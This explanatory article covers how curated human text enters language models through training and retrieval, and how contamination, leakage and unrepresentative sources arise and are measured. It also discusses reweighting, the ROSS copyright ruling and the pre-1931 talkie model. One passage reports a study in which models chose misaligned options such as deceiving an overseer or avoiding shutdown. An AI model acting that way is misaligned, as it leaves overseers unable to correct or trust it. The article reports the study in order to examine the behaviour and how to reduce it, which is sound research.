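# Training and Retrieval with Curated Human Material: Contamination, Leakage and Unrepresentative Sources

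## What it means to train on, or retrieve from, curated human material

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces an answer by choosing tokens one after another. Developers collect much of the text used to train a large model in bulk from the web. Curated human material is the smaller part that people wrote and a developer deliberately selected, such as essays, worked solutions by experts, encyclopedias and recorded debates. A corpus is a collection of documents assembled for training or searching.

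A document in a corpus can affect a model's answers in two ways. Training on it can change the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Or a system can retrieve the document when a question arrives and put it in the context, the text the model receives along with the question. Much of what can go wrong depends on which route the document took. A developer can delete a document from a search index in seconds, but the only sure way to remove its influence from the weights is to retrain the model without it.

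### The route through the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program calculates the loss for each prediction as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 3.0 when p = 0.05. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. The weights accumulate these small adjustments rather than storing each document separately, though a model can still memorize particular passages nearly word for word.

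Reflection, an AI company, pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Training made an average of 1.5 passes over English web text, 2.1 over scientific and technical text and 2.3 over code. A developer who values a source can therefore also train on it more times.

Many developers now add a shorter stage after pretraining, called midtraining. The name reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised text with general text, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Developers raise the share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and quickly lower the learning rate, which sets how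 far each batch moves the weights (*ReMiT*, 2026). For Olmo 3, a model family whose makers published all its training data, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, plus a further 50 or 100 billion of training on long documents. Midtraining is the natural place for curated material because a modest collection makes up a larger share of the data there than it would in pretraining.

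Curated text seems to help most on tasks that resemble it. When Liu and colleagues midtrained a one-billion-parameter model on web text with 20% code mixed in, its loss on a set of Python programs after fine-tuning was 1.888, compared with 2.174 for a model that had seen only web text. Mixing in mathematics or general instructions instead of code left the loss at the web-only level. These models are small by current standards, but the pattern makes sense.

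Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less text. In its most common form, instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and the program usually computes the loss on the answer alone. An essay used as the answer therefore changes the weights directly, while the same essay pasted into the request contributes no loss of its own. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples in a field can be enough. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem and a checker rewards the correct ones. Human text can supply the questions and reference answers, but the model generates the reasoning. Instruction tuning goes over its examples once or twice, while reinforcement learning can return to the same few examples hundreds or thousands of times, as Lambert notes in *Reasoning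 and Inference-Time Scaling*.

A small share of the training text can substantially change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI systems. In each test scenario, the models chose between an acceptable option and a misaligned one, such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown. The baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. On questions for which the team had prepared no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of the run, gave most of the benefit. After identical fine-tuning, when the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the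 added documents still chose the misaligned option less often than the baseline (9% against 34%).

Language models wrote the added documents, and the team generated thousands of them for each question in the main test. So one per cent can have a large effect when the documents directly target a behaviour, but we can't tell from this experiment what effect one per cent of ordinary human essays would have.

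### The route through the context

In retrieval, a system searches a document collection, called the retrieval store, for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, whose weights do not change. The technique is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (2026) describes the usual pipeline.

A retrieval system first splits each document into passages called chunks. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 512-token chunks, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 50 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary would probably stay whole in one of them. Splitting can lose the correct answer without anyone noticing later. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used chunks of 80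 to 140 tokens without overlap, discarded the shortest fragments, and recorded for each chunk size whether the correct answer was still present before any search.

A second, smaller model then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together. The lists had 384 numbers in the second of those studies and 1,536 in the biomedical one. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of the same length, and the retriever, the component that scores and ranks passages, compares the two. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for a question q and a passage e as

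sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products; the bottom line treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the arrows' lengths. If a question has the embedding (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. A passage at (6, 8) scores 1 because it points in the same direction as the question and the measure ignores differences in length. A high score means that two texts have similar content, but it doesn't measure whether the passage is true or whether its author was typical of any group.

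The retriever passes the k highest-scoring chunks to the model. The developer sets k, often to a small number, and the experiments with short chunks tried 2 to 5. A template combines the chunks with the question. The sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes an instruction to answer only from the context provided and to admit when the context is insufficient. Even with this instruction, the model still uses its trained weights, so its answer reflects both its training and the retrieved text. Some methods combine the two more deliberately by putting retrieved passages into the training examples.

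### Why developers want it, and what kinds there are

The cheap alternative to curated material is a web crawl, which has well-known defects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Common Crawl, the public archive on which most large training corpora draw, is not a random sample of the internet. It favours wikis, news sites and blogs, is mostly in English, and contains a lot of hate speech. Developers filter it, but quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text introduce another skew because they tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

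Hand-picked sources can offer better text and a clearer record of where it came from. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes books for their careful editing and long stretches of connected prose. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti et al., 2025) presents 242 billion tokens of public-domain books from Harvard Library and stresses the need for a clear chain of provenance. Wikipedia is the obvious example among reference works. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers, who can get the articles as a downloadable file or a live feed. It also ranks Wikipedia among the highest-quality datasets for training. Wikimedia Enterprise is selling this data, but developers often build quality filters on Wikipedia, which suggests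 that many of them share its opinion.

Developers want expert solutions to problems that a model never solves, because reinforcement learning teaches it nothing when no attempt earns a reward. Those are the problems they would most like it to learn from. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, therefore collected 669 Olympiad problems with proofs by a coach of the US team, who gave permission. Such solutions are scarce, and the paper cites a cost that could exceed $1,000 for each one. Experts also write for human readers and skip steps, and training a model to copy their solutions directly makes it reason worse. Mendes and colleagues had the model first expand each solution into detailed steps of its own. With fewer than 1,000 solutions, they report gains of up to 31% in the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. *Strategy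 Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points to a related difficulty. Across 4,895 problems, people and models often reached correct answers by systematically different strategies.

Essays and recorded arguments show how people reason about questions that have no answer key. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026) describes a much-used collection of 402 persuasive essays from a website where writers post drafts for comment. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) offers more than 3.5 million documents from American school and college debating. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is much smaller, with 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety, but experts rated each critique for qualities such as strength and clarity. Its premise is that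 people can judge an argument about free will more reliably than whether free will exists.

Lambert reports that large machine-written datasets now work best for instruction tuning, but that human writing is still necessary for unfamiliar tasks, currently including some in healthcare and law. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a set of about 250 million mathematics problems for which two other language models wrote the solutions. The human contribution to a dataset can also be hard to identify. For *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic books, a logic program kept the 156 in which two duties truly conflict, and the researchers paired each one with five ethical theories to make 780 training prompts. The conflicts come from human authors, but the model may have written the wording.

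### Three faults and how to test for them

A corpus is contaminated when it contains text that should not be there: test questions, text from after a cutoff date, or machine-written text in a corpus meant to be human. The basic check is to search the corpus for such text. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) removed every midtraining document that shared a run of 13 words with any test example. The same mixture contained the official practice questions for several of those tests. Including them is ordinary procedure, so researchers have to decide what counts as forbidden before they search. A search for shared wording also misses semantic duplicates, which are documents that match a test question in content but not in wording.

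Leakage is private or protected text reaching someone who should not have it, from the model's weights or from the retrieval store. A search of the corpus can show that it contains private text, but testing whether that text gets out requires attacking the finished system, either by prompting the model until it repeats a passage from its training data (extraction) or by querying the retrieval store as a user who is not authorized to see the document. Ettinger and colleagues use "data leakage" differently, for test material that has entered the training data, which is contamination as defined above.

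Representativeness is how closely the people or views in a corpus, or in a model's answers, match those of a stated population. Testing it requires naming that population and comparing against outside figures, such as a census or an opinion survey. OpenAssistant is a set of training conversations by more than 13,000 volunteers, but Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of its annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, one person rated 946 of the 951 critiques. That is defensible if the ratings are meant to measure expert judgement, but not if they are meant to measure what people in general find persuasive.

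### An invented archive

Suppose a developer has an archive of 10,000 essays in which people reason through practical and moral dilemmas, such as whether to move a parent into a care home or report a colleague who is also a friend. University graduates wrote 70% of the essays, and some contain private details, such as a relative's diagnosis or a neighbour's debts. The archive and its figures are invented. The closest real collection is probably the one in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which gathers 22,451 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 684,360 comments that give a verdict and a reason.

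The archive can have any of the three faults without the others. If an ethics test includes a dilemma taken from one of the essays, the archive contaminates that test, no matter who wrote the essay or how harmless its contents are. Removing that essay still leaves the 7,000 graduates and the neighbour's debts in the archive. Whether 70% is too many graduates depends on the population the archive is meant to represent. It would be far too many for the adults of most countries and perhaps too few for hospital doctors. Fixing one fault can also worsen another. If a developer deletes every essay that mentions an illness, the archive has less private information to leak, but it also loses the essays of many people who live with one.

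The archive's influence depends on how the developer uses it. At 1,000 words an essay, it would come to roughly 13 million tokens. That is less than a millionth of the text in a pretraining run like Beam's and about one part in 7,700 of a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, unless the developer repeated it. In fine-tuning, the archive could be the whole dataset, and every example would then reflect its writers' outlook. For retrieval, splitting it into overlapping 512-token chunks would yield some 30,000 passages. If the system retrieved five passages for a question about a sick neighbour, three could come from the same essay.

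## Choosing sources and measuring whom they represent

A developer who wants a corpus to represent people should specify which people before looking at any documents. If the developer starts with the documents already to hand and describes the population afterwards, the description can be made to fit almost any archive. After specifying the population, the developer should list who wrote the candidate sources, then check for permission to use them, select from them, and finally reweight whatever is still out of proportion.

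### Naming the population

The population "adults living in England in 2026" is specific enough to check a source against, because official statistics cover their ages and schooling, and surveys record some of their opinions. "People who face moral dilemmas" is too vague for this comparison.

The developer also has to decide what the model should do when those people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims. A model can set out the range of views, answer faithfully from one stated perspective, or reproduce how common each view is. These aims require different corpora. To explain a position held by 3% of adults, a model needs enough good essays defending it, which may mean far more than 3% of the corpus. If the corpus is meant to match the population, those essays should make up 3% of it.

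A description of the population that a corpus represents should also include a date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose AI assistants keep a running estimate of each user's values and pull the user towards it. When conditions changed and the estimate lagged behind, a strong pull could hold people to values that no longer suited their circumstances. This result follows from the model's assumptions and was not measured in real users. Still, a corpus collected once and used for years lags behind the people it represents in much the same way.

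### Where skew enters

Most families who argue over moving a parent into a care home write nothing about it. A few write, fewer publish, and a library or a scanning project keeps only some of what they publish. Most of the selection happens before a developer lists the candidate sources.

Old books are the easiest to use freely under copyright, so a public-domain collection such as Harvard's mostly represents earlier generations, and only the writers whom publishers chose to print and librarians chose to buy. The model talkie, trained on text from before 1931, is an extreme case. A developer who keeps only English text also excludes everyone who writes only in other languages.

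Filtering can also change whom a collection represents. The quality filters favour wealthy, educated, urban areas, and detectors of machine-written text can throw out human writing too. Even a mild preference can shift the balance. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the graduates' essays in the invented archive and 60% of the others. That leaves 5,600 essays by graduates and 1,800 by everyone else, raising the graduates' share from 70% to 76%.

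Developers also hire people to write examples and rate answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, drawn largely from Western, educated and rich populations. The study used a broader group of 1,500 people in 75 countries, who described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and every other value was requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant, with some asking for sourced claims, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views.

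All 1,500 respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, so even this sample leaves out most of the world. Sorting their answers into values also took considerable judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). I trust the finding that people want different things more than any particular percentage.

A developer can't undo these selections but can record who wrote each source, when and in what language, and who selected it and for what purpose. An author's age or schooling often has to be recorded as "unknown", and later corrections then can't use it.

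### Permission, and the Westlaw decision

In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled for the first time on whether a company may train an AI system on copyrighted text without permission. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had used thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search engine. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of the points of law in court opinions, the sort of material that developers of curated corpora want. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the case.

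Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how ROSS built its training data. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's staff took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had already linked to that headnote. ROSS therefore got the wording of many questions and, in effect, many of the correct answers from Westlaw.

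The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. ROSS had argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best". Taking only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's headnotes did not help ROSS's case. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court's rejection of convenience as an excuse: "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS could have written its own questions from some ten million public opinions.

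The ruling has limits. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". According to Brinsa, the court left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly. The decision binds federal courts in only a few states. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reach almost immediately in other AI cases. A company training a general chatbot could argue that its purpose and market are different, and the decision doesn't settle that argument.

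The court opinions were free for anyone to use, but their curation was protected. Worked solutions to public exam questions or notes on an old text may raise the same issue, especially if the developer means to compete with whoever wrote them. Asking permission avoids the legal risk but adds another selection step, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse or never reply. The developer should therefore count who is left after seeking permission.

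### Choosing unrepresentative sources on purpose

A representative corpus is sometimes the wrong goal. Someone who asks whether two drugs interact wants what pharmacists know, and adding the public's guesses in proportion would make the answer worse. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) contrast asking what the US corporate tax rate is with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. More evidence should narrow the possible answers to the first question to one, while for the second it should give a more accurate picture of how far the owners disagree.

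A similar argument applies to moral quality. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and a model trained on a corpus that faithfully represented them would have learned to accept it too. A developer might reasonably prefer essays whose writers get the facts right, consider the people who are absent and follow an argument through, even if few people write that way. Some developers already train models on short lists of principles, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale trace partly to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a document that was not chosen for matching average opinion.

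However, somebody has to judge quality, and their background can affect what they choose. If graduates rate the essays and prefer prose like their own, selecting for quality will bring back the skew towards graduates, now labelled as quality. Expertise can also be narrower than it looks. A professor of ethics may be better than most people at finding the flaw in an argument about care homes, but know less about care homes than a daughter who has nursed her father for nine years. People also disagree about whether experts deserve this deference, as the different meanings of truthfulness showed.

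I find the case for using experts strong where someone can check their answers independently, as with drug interactions or mathematical proofs. It is weaker for moral quality, where the only check is another person's judgement. A developer can still use experts there, but should then describe the corpus as, say, the reasoning of hospital ethicists, and not claim that it shows how people in general think. Many subjects need both expert and representative sources. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccination, where attitudes differ between populations even when the medical evidence is clear. Clinicians are the right source for that evidence, but a poor source for what worried parents believe.

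### Reweighting the archive

Suppose the developer does want the archive to represent a country's adults, of whom 35% are graduates. The usual correction gives each essay a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the archive:

graduates: 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5
everyone else: 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17

The 7,000 graduate essays now count as 3,500 and the other 3,000 count as 6,500. The total is still 10,000, but the archive has become less informative, because more of any result now depends on fewer writers. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, usually credited to Leslie Kish:

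n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)
= 10,000² / (7,000 × 0.5² + 3,000 × 2.17²)
≈ 6,300

If the developer estimates what share of writers would report a colleague who is also a friend, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 6,300 essays collected in the right proportions, which is a modest loss of precision. Discarding graduate essays until the proportions are right would instead leave 4,615 essays in all.

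In training, the developer can apply the weights by drawing each non-graduate essay 4.3 times as often as each graduate essay, but the repetition makes the model more likely to memorise the non-graduate essays. Longer essays also have more influence, because the training program computes its loss on tokens. If graduates' essays average 1,150 words and the others 650, graduates supply about 80% of the words before weighting and 49% afterwards, well above the intended 35%. To give writers equal influence, the developer must also account for essay length.

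Weighting an archive to correct one characteristic can make it less representative on another. If a writing project in one city produced 60% of the non-graduate essays but only 10% of the graduate essays, weighting for education would raise the city's share of the archive from 25% to 42.5%. Weighting for education and city together would fix this, but the developer would need to know how many people in the population have each combination of the two, and often only the separate totals exist. Wu and colleagues faced this problem across 131 countries and multiplied the separate shares together, which assumes that the characteristics are unrelated. In a population with 35% graduates and 20% over-65s, that method gives 7% graduates over 65, which would be too high wherever older people had less chance to go to university.

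Weighting can't supply views that nobody recorded. If the archive has no essays by people who cannot read, the formula divides by zero. If it has two, the developer can give them a very large weight, but the model still learns from only two people. A more common problem, and a harder one to notice, is that weighting treats people without degrees who write long essays about their dilemmas as representative of those who don't, though the two groups probably differ. The only remedy is to collect the missing material, for instance by interviewing people who would never have sent in an essay.

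### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

A balanced corpus doesn't guarantee a balanced model, so researchers also test the model's answers. They give it multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and compare the probability it assigns to each option with the share of people who chose that option.

Suppose 50% of respondents to a survey say it is "often" acceptable to move a confused parent into a care home against the parent's wishes, 30% say "sometimes" and 20% say "never". Model A gives those answers probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and Model B gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. Both models misplace 30% of the probability. Model A's error seems worse, however, because it shifts that 30% from "often" to "never", while Model B's error shifts it only to "sometimes".

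The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, captures this. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share moved multiplied by how far it moves:

W₁(P, Q) = min Σ γ(i, j) × |i − j|

Here γ(i, j) is the share of answers moved from option i to option j, and the minimum runs over every set of moves that turns P into Q. For Model A, the minimum comes from moving 30% of the answers two steps, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. For Model B, it comes from moving 30% one step, so the distance is 0.3. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is 2 in this example, puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale.

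The measure makes sense only when the options have an order. If a question asks whom one would go to for advice, the answers "my doctor", "my priest" and "my sister" have no natural distance between them. For questions with unordered options, Wu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order and is 0 when two distributions are identical.

The best-known early study of this kind is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. They asked nine models about 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and used the Wasserstein distance to compare the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the groups was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models tuned with human ratings gave answers closer to those of liberal and highly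 educated respondents, and the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are more dated than the method.

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to 2,088 questions and 131 countries. They told four small open models only which nationality to answer for, and the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was between 0.32 and 0.42. That is further than Model A's reversal of the care-home survey, which would score about 0.26 or 0.31, depending on the base of the logarithm. The researchers then had a model invent several perspectives within each of many demographic groups and averaged the resulting answers, which reduced the distance to between 0.27 and 0.29. Part of the original gap probably came from treating each nation as if everyone in it shared one view.

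Training directly on survey answers had mixed results. Fine-tuning on some questions and testing on others gave the best score of all for one model, 0.217 (lower is better), but another scored 0.539, worse than the 0.394 it had scored when only told the country.

Oddly, giving every demographic group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by their share of the population. The groups were simulated, and the larger ones tended to have larger errors, so counting them less happened to help. This is not an argument against the weights of 0.5 and 2.17, because in a survey of real people the national result is by definition the average of the groups weighted by size.

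A good overall match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still correctly predicts 50% overall, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Researchers therefore need to check subgroups, but these shouldn't be too small. With 40 respondents, sampling error alone can be about 15 percentage points either way.

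### A skewed slice from a fair collection

Retrieval can introduce further skew. Even if the archive matches the population perfectly, the model reads only the few passages that the retriever selects, and chance alone can leave a view out. If 20% of the essays express a view and the system picks five at random, the chance of missing that view is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With twenty essays, it is about 1%.

Retrievers favour passages that resemble the question, so a question in formal English may bring up more essays by graduates. Agrawal and colleagues cite one benchmark on which retrievers favoured supporting views (about 58.5%) and another on which retrievers found every perspective in only 40% of cases. A standard fix is to penalise passages that resemble those already chosen. This can narrow the range of views further, because two people who disagree about care homes use much the same words, so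 the penalty may exclude one of them.

Opinion-Aware RAG changes the documents before anyone searches them. A language model reads each document and lists the subjects the writer expresses an opinion about. For each one, it records whether the opinion is positive or negative, how strong it is, which emotions appear and what kind of person seems to be writing. The system then splits the document into one entry per opinion and includes these labels in the entry's text. A seller's post that praises a shipping service and complains about fees becomes two entries, and a search about fees can find the complaint.

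The researchers tried this on more than 10,000 documents from a forum for online sellers and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels. They scored each opinion from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) and measured the Wasserstein distance between the scores of the 20 retrieved documents and those of the whole collection.

| Collection | Ordinary retrieval | Opinion-aware retrieval | Reduction |
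|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

Neighbouring scores are 10 points apart, so the forum improvement is about a sixth of that gap. Agrawal and colleagues report that it is statistically significant with 10, 40 and 60 retrieved documents, but they don't list 20, the number used for the 18% figure. In a blind comparison of answers to 48 questions about the forum, five judges preferred the opinion-aware version 79.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%). The judges were the researchers' colleagues, all middle-aged and living in the US.

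It isn't clear how much the opinion labels contribute. With one of the language models used to prepare the documents, splitting alone retrieved a wider spread of opinion than splitting plus labels (13.1 against 11.56 on the study's measure). The method also reduced the variety of authors. The retrieved forum documents covered 68.1% of business-size categories, down from 78.3%. The researchers explain that much of the earlier variety came from off-topic documents, and that coverage improved among on-topic ones. Even so, only 35.4% of the documents the new system retrieved mentioned the thing in question, up from 24.8%.

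The study's largest limitation is its standard of comparison. It treats each collection as the population, so success means matching the opinions of sellers who post on a forum and guests who write reviews. If angry guests write more reviews than contented ones, even results with a perfect score would overrepresent angry guests. The researchers acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that they chose topics that already divided opinion, which may overstate the gains.

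Fees and hotel rooms are also much easier to score than moral reasoning. Two essays on the care home can both be strongly negative, one because the parent would be lonely and the other because the family would lose the house, yet get the same score on a scale from −30 to +30. For the invented archive, a developer would need to label the reasons as well as the verdict, and check by hand whether a language model assigns those labels correctly. The developer would also need to test the answers separately, because a balanced set of passages can still lead to a slanted answer.

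## Keeping later text and machine-written text out of the corpus

A developer who chooses sources carefully still has to check that the documents match their catalogue entries. A book catalogued under 1890 may have an introduction from 1975, and someone may have submitted a chatbot's essay as their own. Both are contamination, which researchers call temporal leakage when the stray text dates from after the corpus's cutoff.

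### talkie, a model meant to stop at 1930

The best case to study is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. They want to test whether such a model can anticipate later events or arrive at later inventions, and any later text that leaked into the corpus would spoil those tests. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so this is no substitute for training only on earlier text.

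Later text can enter the corpus because the recorded date is wrong or because a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Periodicals are especially prone to this problem, because the catalogue date for a series can be the year of its first volume, which lets later volumes pass a date filter. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which they built mostly from Harvard's public-domain books. The model could still date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and they traced the answer to a series on US mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

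Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with an anachronism classifier, which they describe only as document-level and based on n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Such a classifier typically looks for phrases that are common after the cutoff and rare before it, scores each document on them, and discards documents that score too high. Because the filter keeps or discards whole documents, it can remove a 300-word modern footnote from a 100,000-word novel of 1850 only by discarding the novel. Phrases can also be ambiguous. "President Roosevelt" appears in many newspapers from the 1900s, when Theodore Roosevelt held the office, and "a new deal" is an old expression from card games.

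Some later text got into the corpus. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws, though it misdated two of them to 1935. The report attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. The larger model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

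### Measuring the leak

A few revealing answers don't show how much later text a model has absorbed. One way to measure it is to give the model descriptions of dated events and record how improbable it finds them, in bits per byte:

BPB = total loss / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

A 100-byte description with a total loss of 69.3 scores 1.0. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* this way. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. This suggests that most later text is missing from the corpus, but an average over thousands of events can easily hide a few leaks.

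A corpus can also run short of text before its nominal cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model with a nominal cutoff of 1840 and divided its scores by a modern model's, to allow for passages that are hard for any model. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. However, it began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the relevant part of the corpus end in 1820. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, had already found that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the reported one and vary between sources.

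Luo and colleagues tested for leakage more directly, with 1,744 questions about events on Wikipedia's timelines. The instruction-tuned talkie gave the right year and some further correct detail for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When answers needed only some correct detail beyond the question, the model scored 53.3% before the cutoff and 0.9% after, or about nine leaked events.

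That is a small leak, but the test works only if the model can recall what it has read. Before instruction tuning, talkie met the strict standard on 2.9% of the earlier events, so a score of zero on later ones would have been weak evidence that its corpus was clean. Questions about events also can't detect later values or attitudes, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. How much a leak matters depends on the experiment. Knowing about the United Nations would ruin a test of forecasting the 1940s but wouldn't help talkie write Python, another skill its developers tested.

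Retrieval has the same problem when a system is supposed to search only documents from before a cutoff date. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter and found that 1.37% still stated facts from after the cutoff. One such result can reveal the answer to a forecasting question.

### The price of bad transcription

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text came from a physical source. Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) handles old pages badly, and one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "City" into "Cit4". Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computing, training on conventional OCR text gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of training on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleaning of the OCR text with pattern-matching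 rules raised this to about 70%.

Newer transcription systems, which use models that read images and generate text, are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. Presumably, when a word is illegible, the system fills in a likely one based on modern text. The developer therefore has to choose between noise that slows learning and cleaner text that may be contaminated. An invented modern fact in a fluent sentence is also harder to spot than noise. The talkie team is building its own OCR system for historical text to avoid this choice.

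### A modern judge

Later training can give a model modern habits even if every text in its corpus is correctly dated. Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made instruction data for this reason. They first fine-tuned talkie on question-and-answer pairs made from old books such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then talkie wrote answers to new prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred answers more likely. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

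After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles. The judge's preferences between answers were enough to pass on a modern style, so checking the training text for modern phrases would not have caught the problem. A last round of fine-tuning brought in modern writing more directly, through conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The developers hope eventually to use their historical models as judges.

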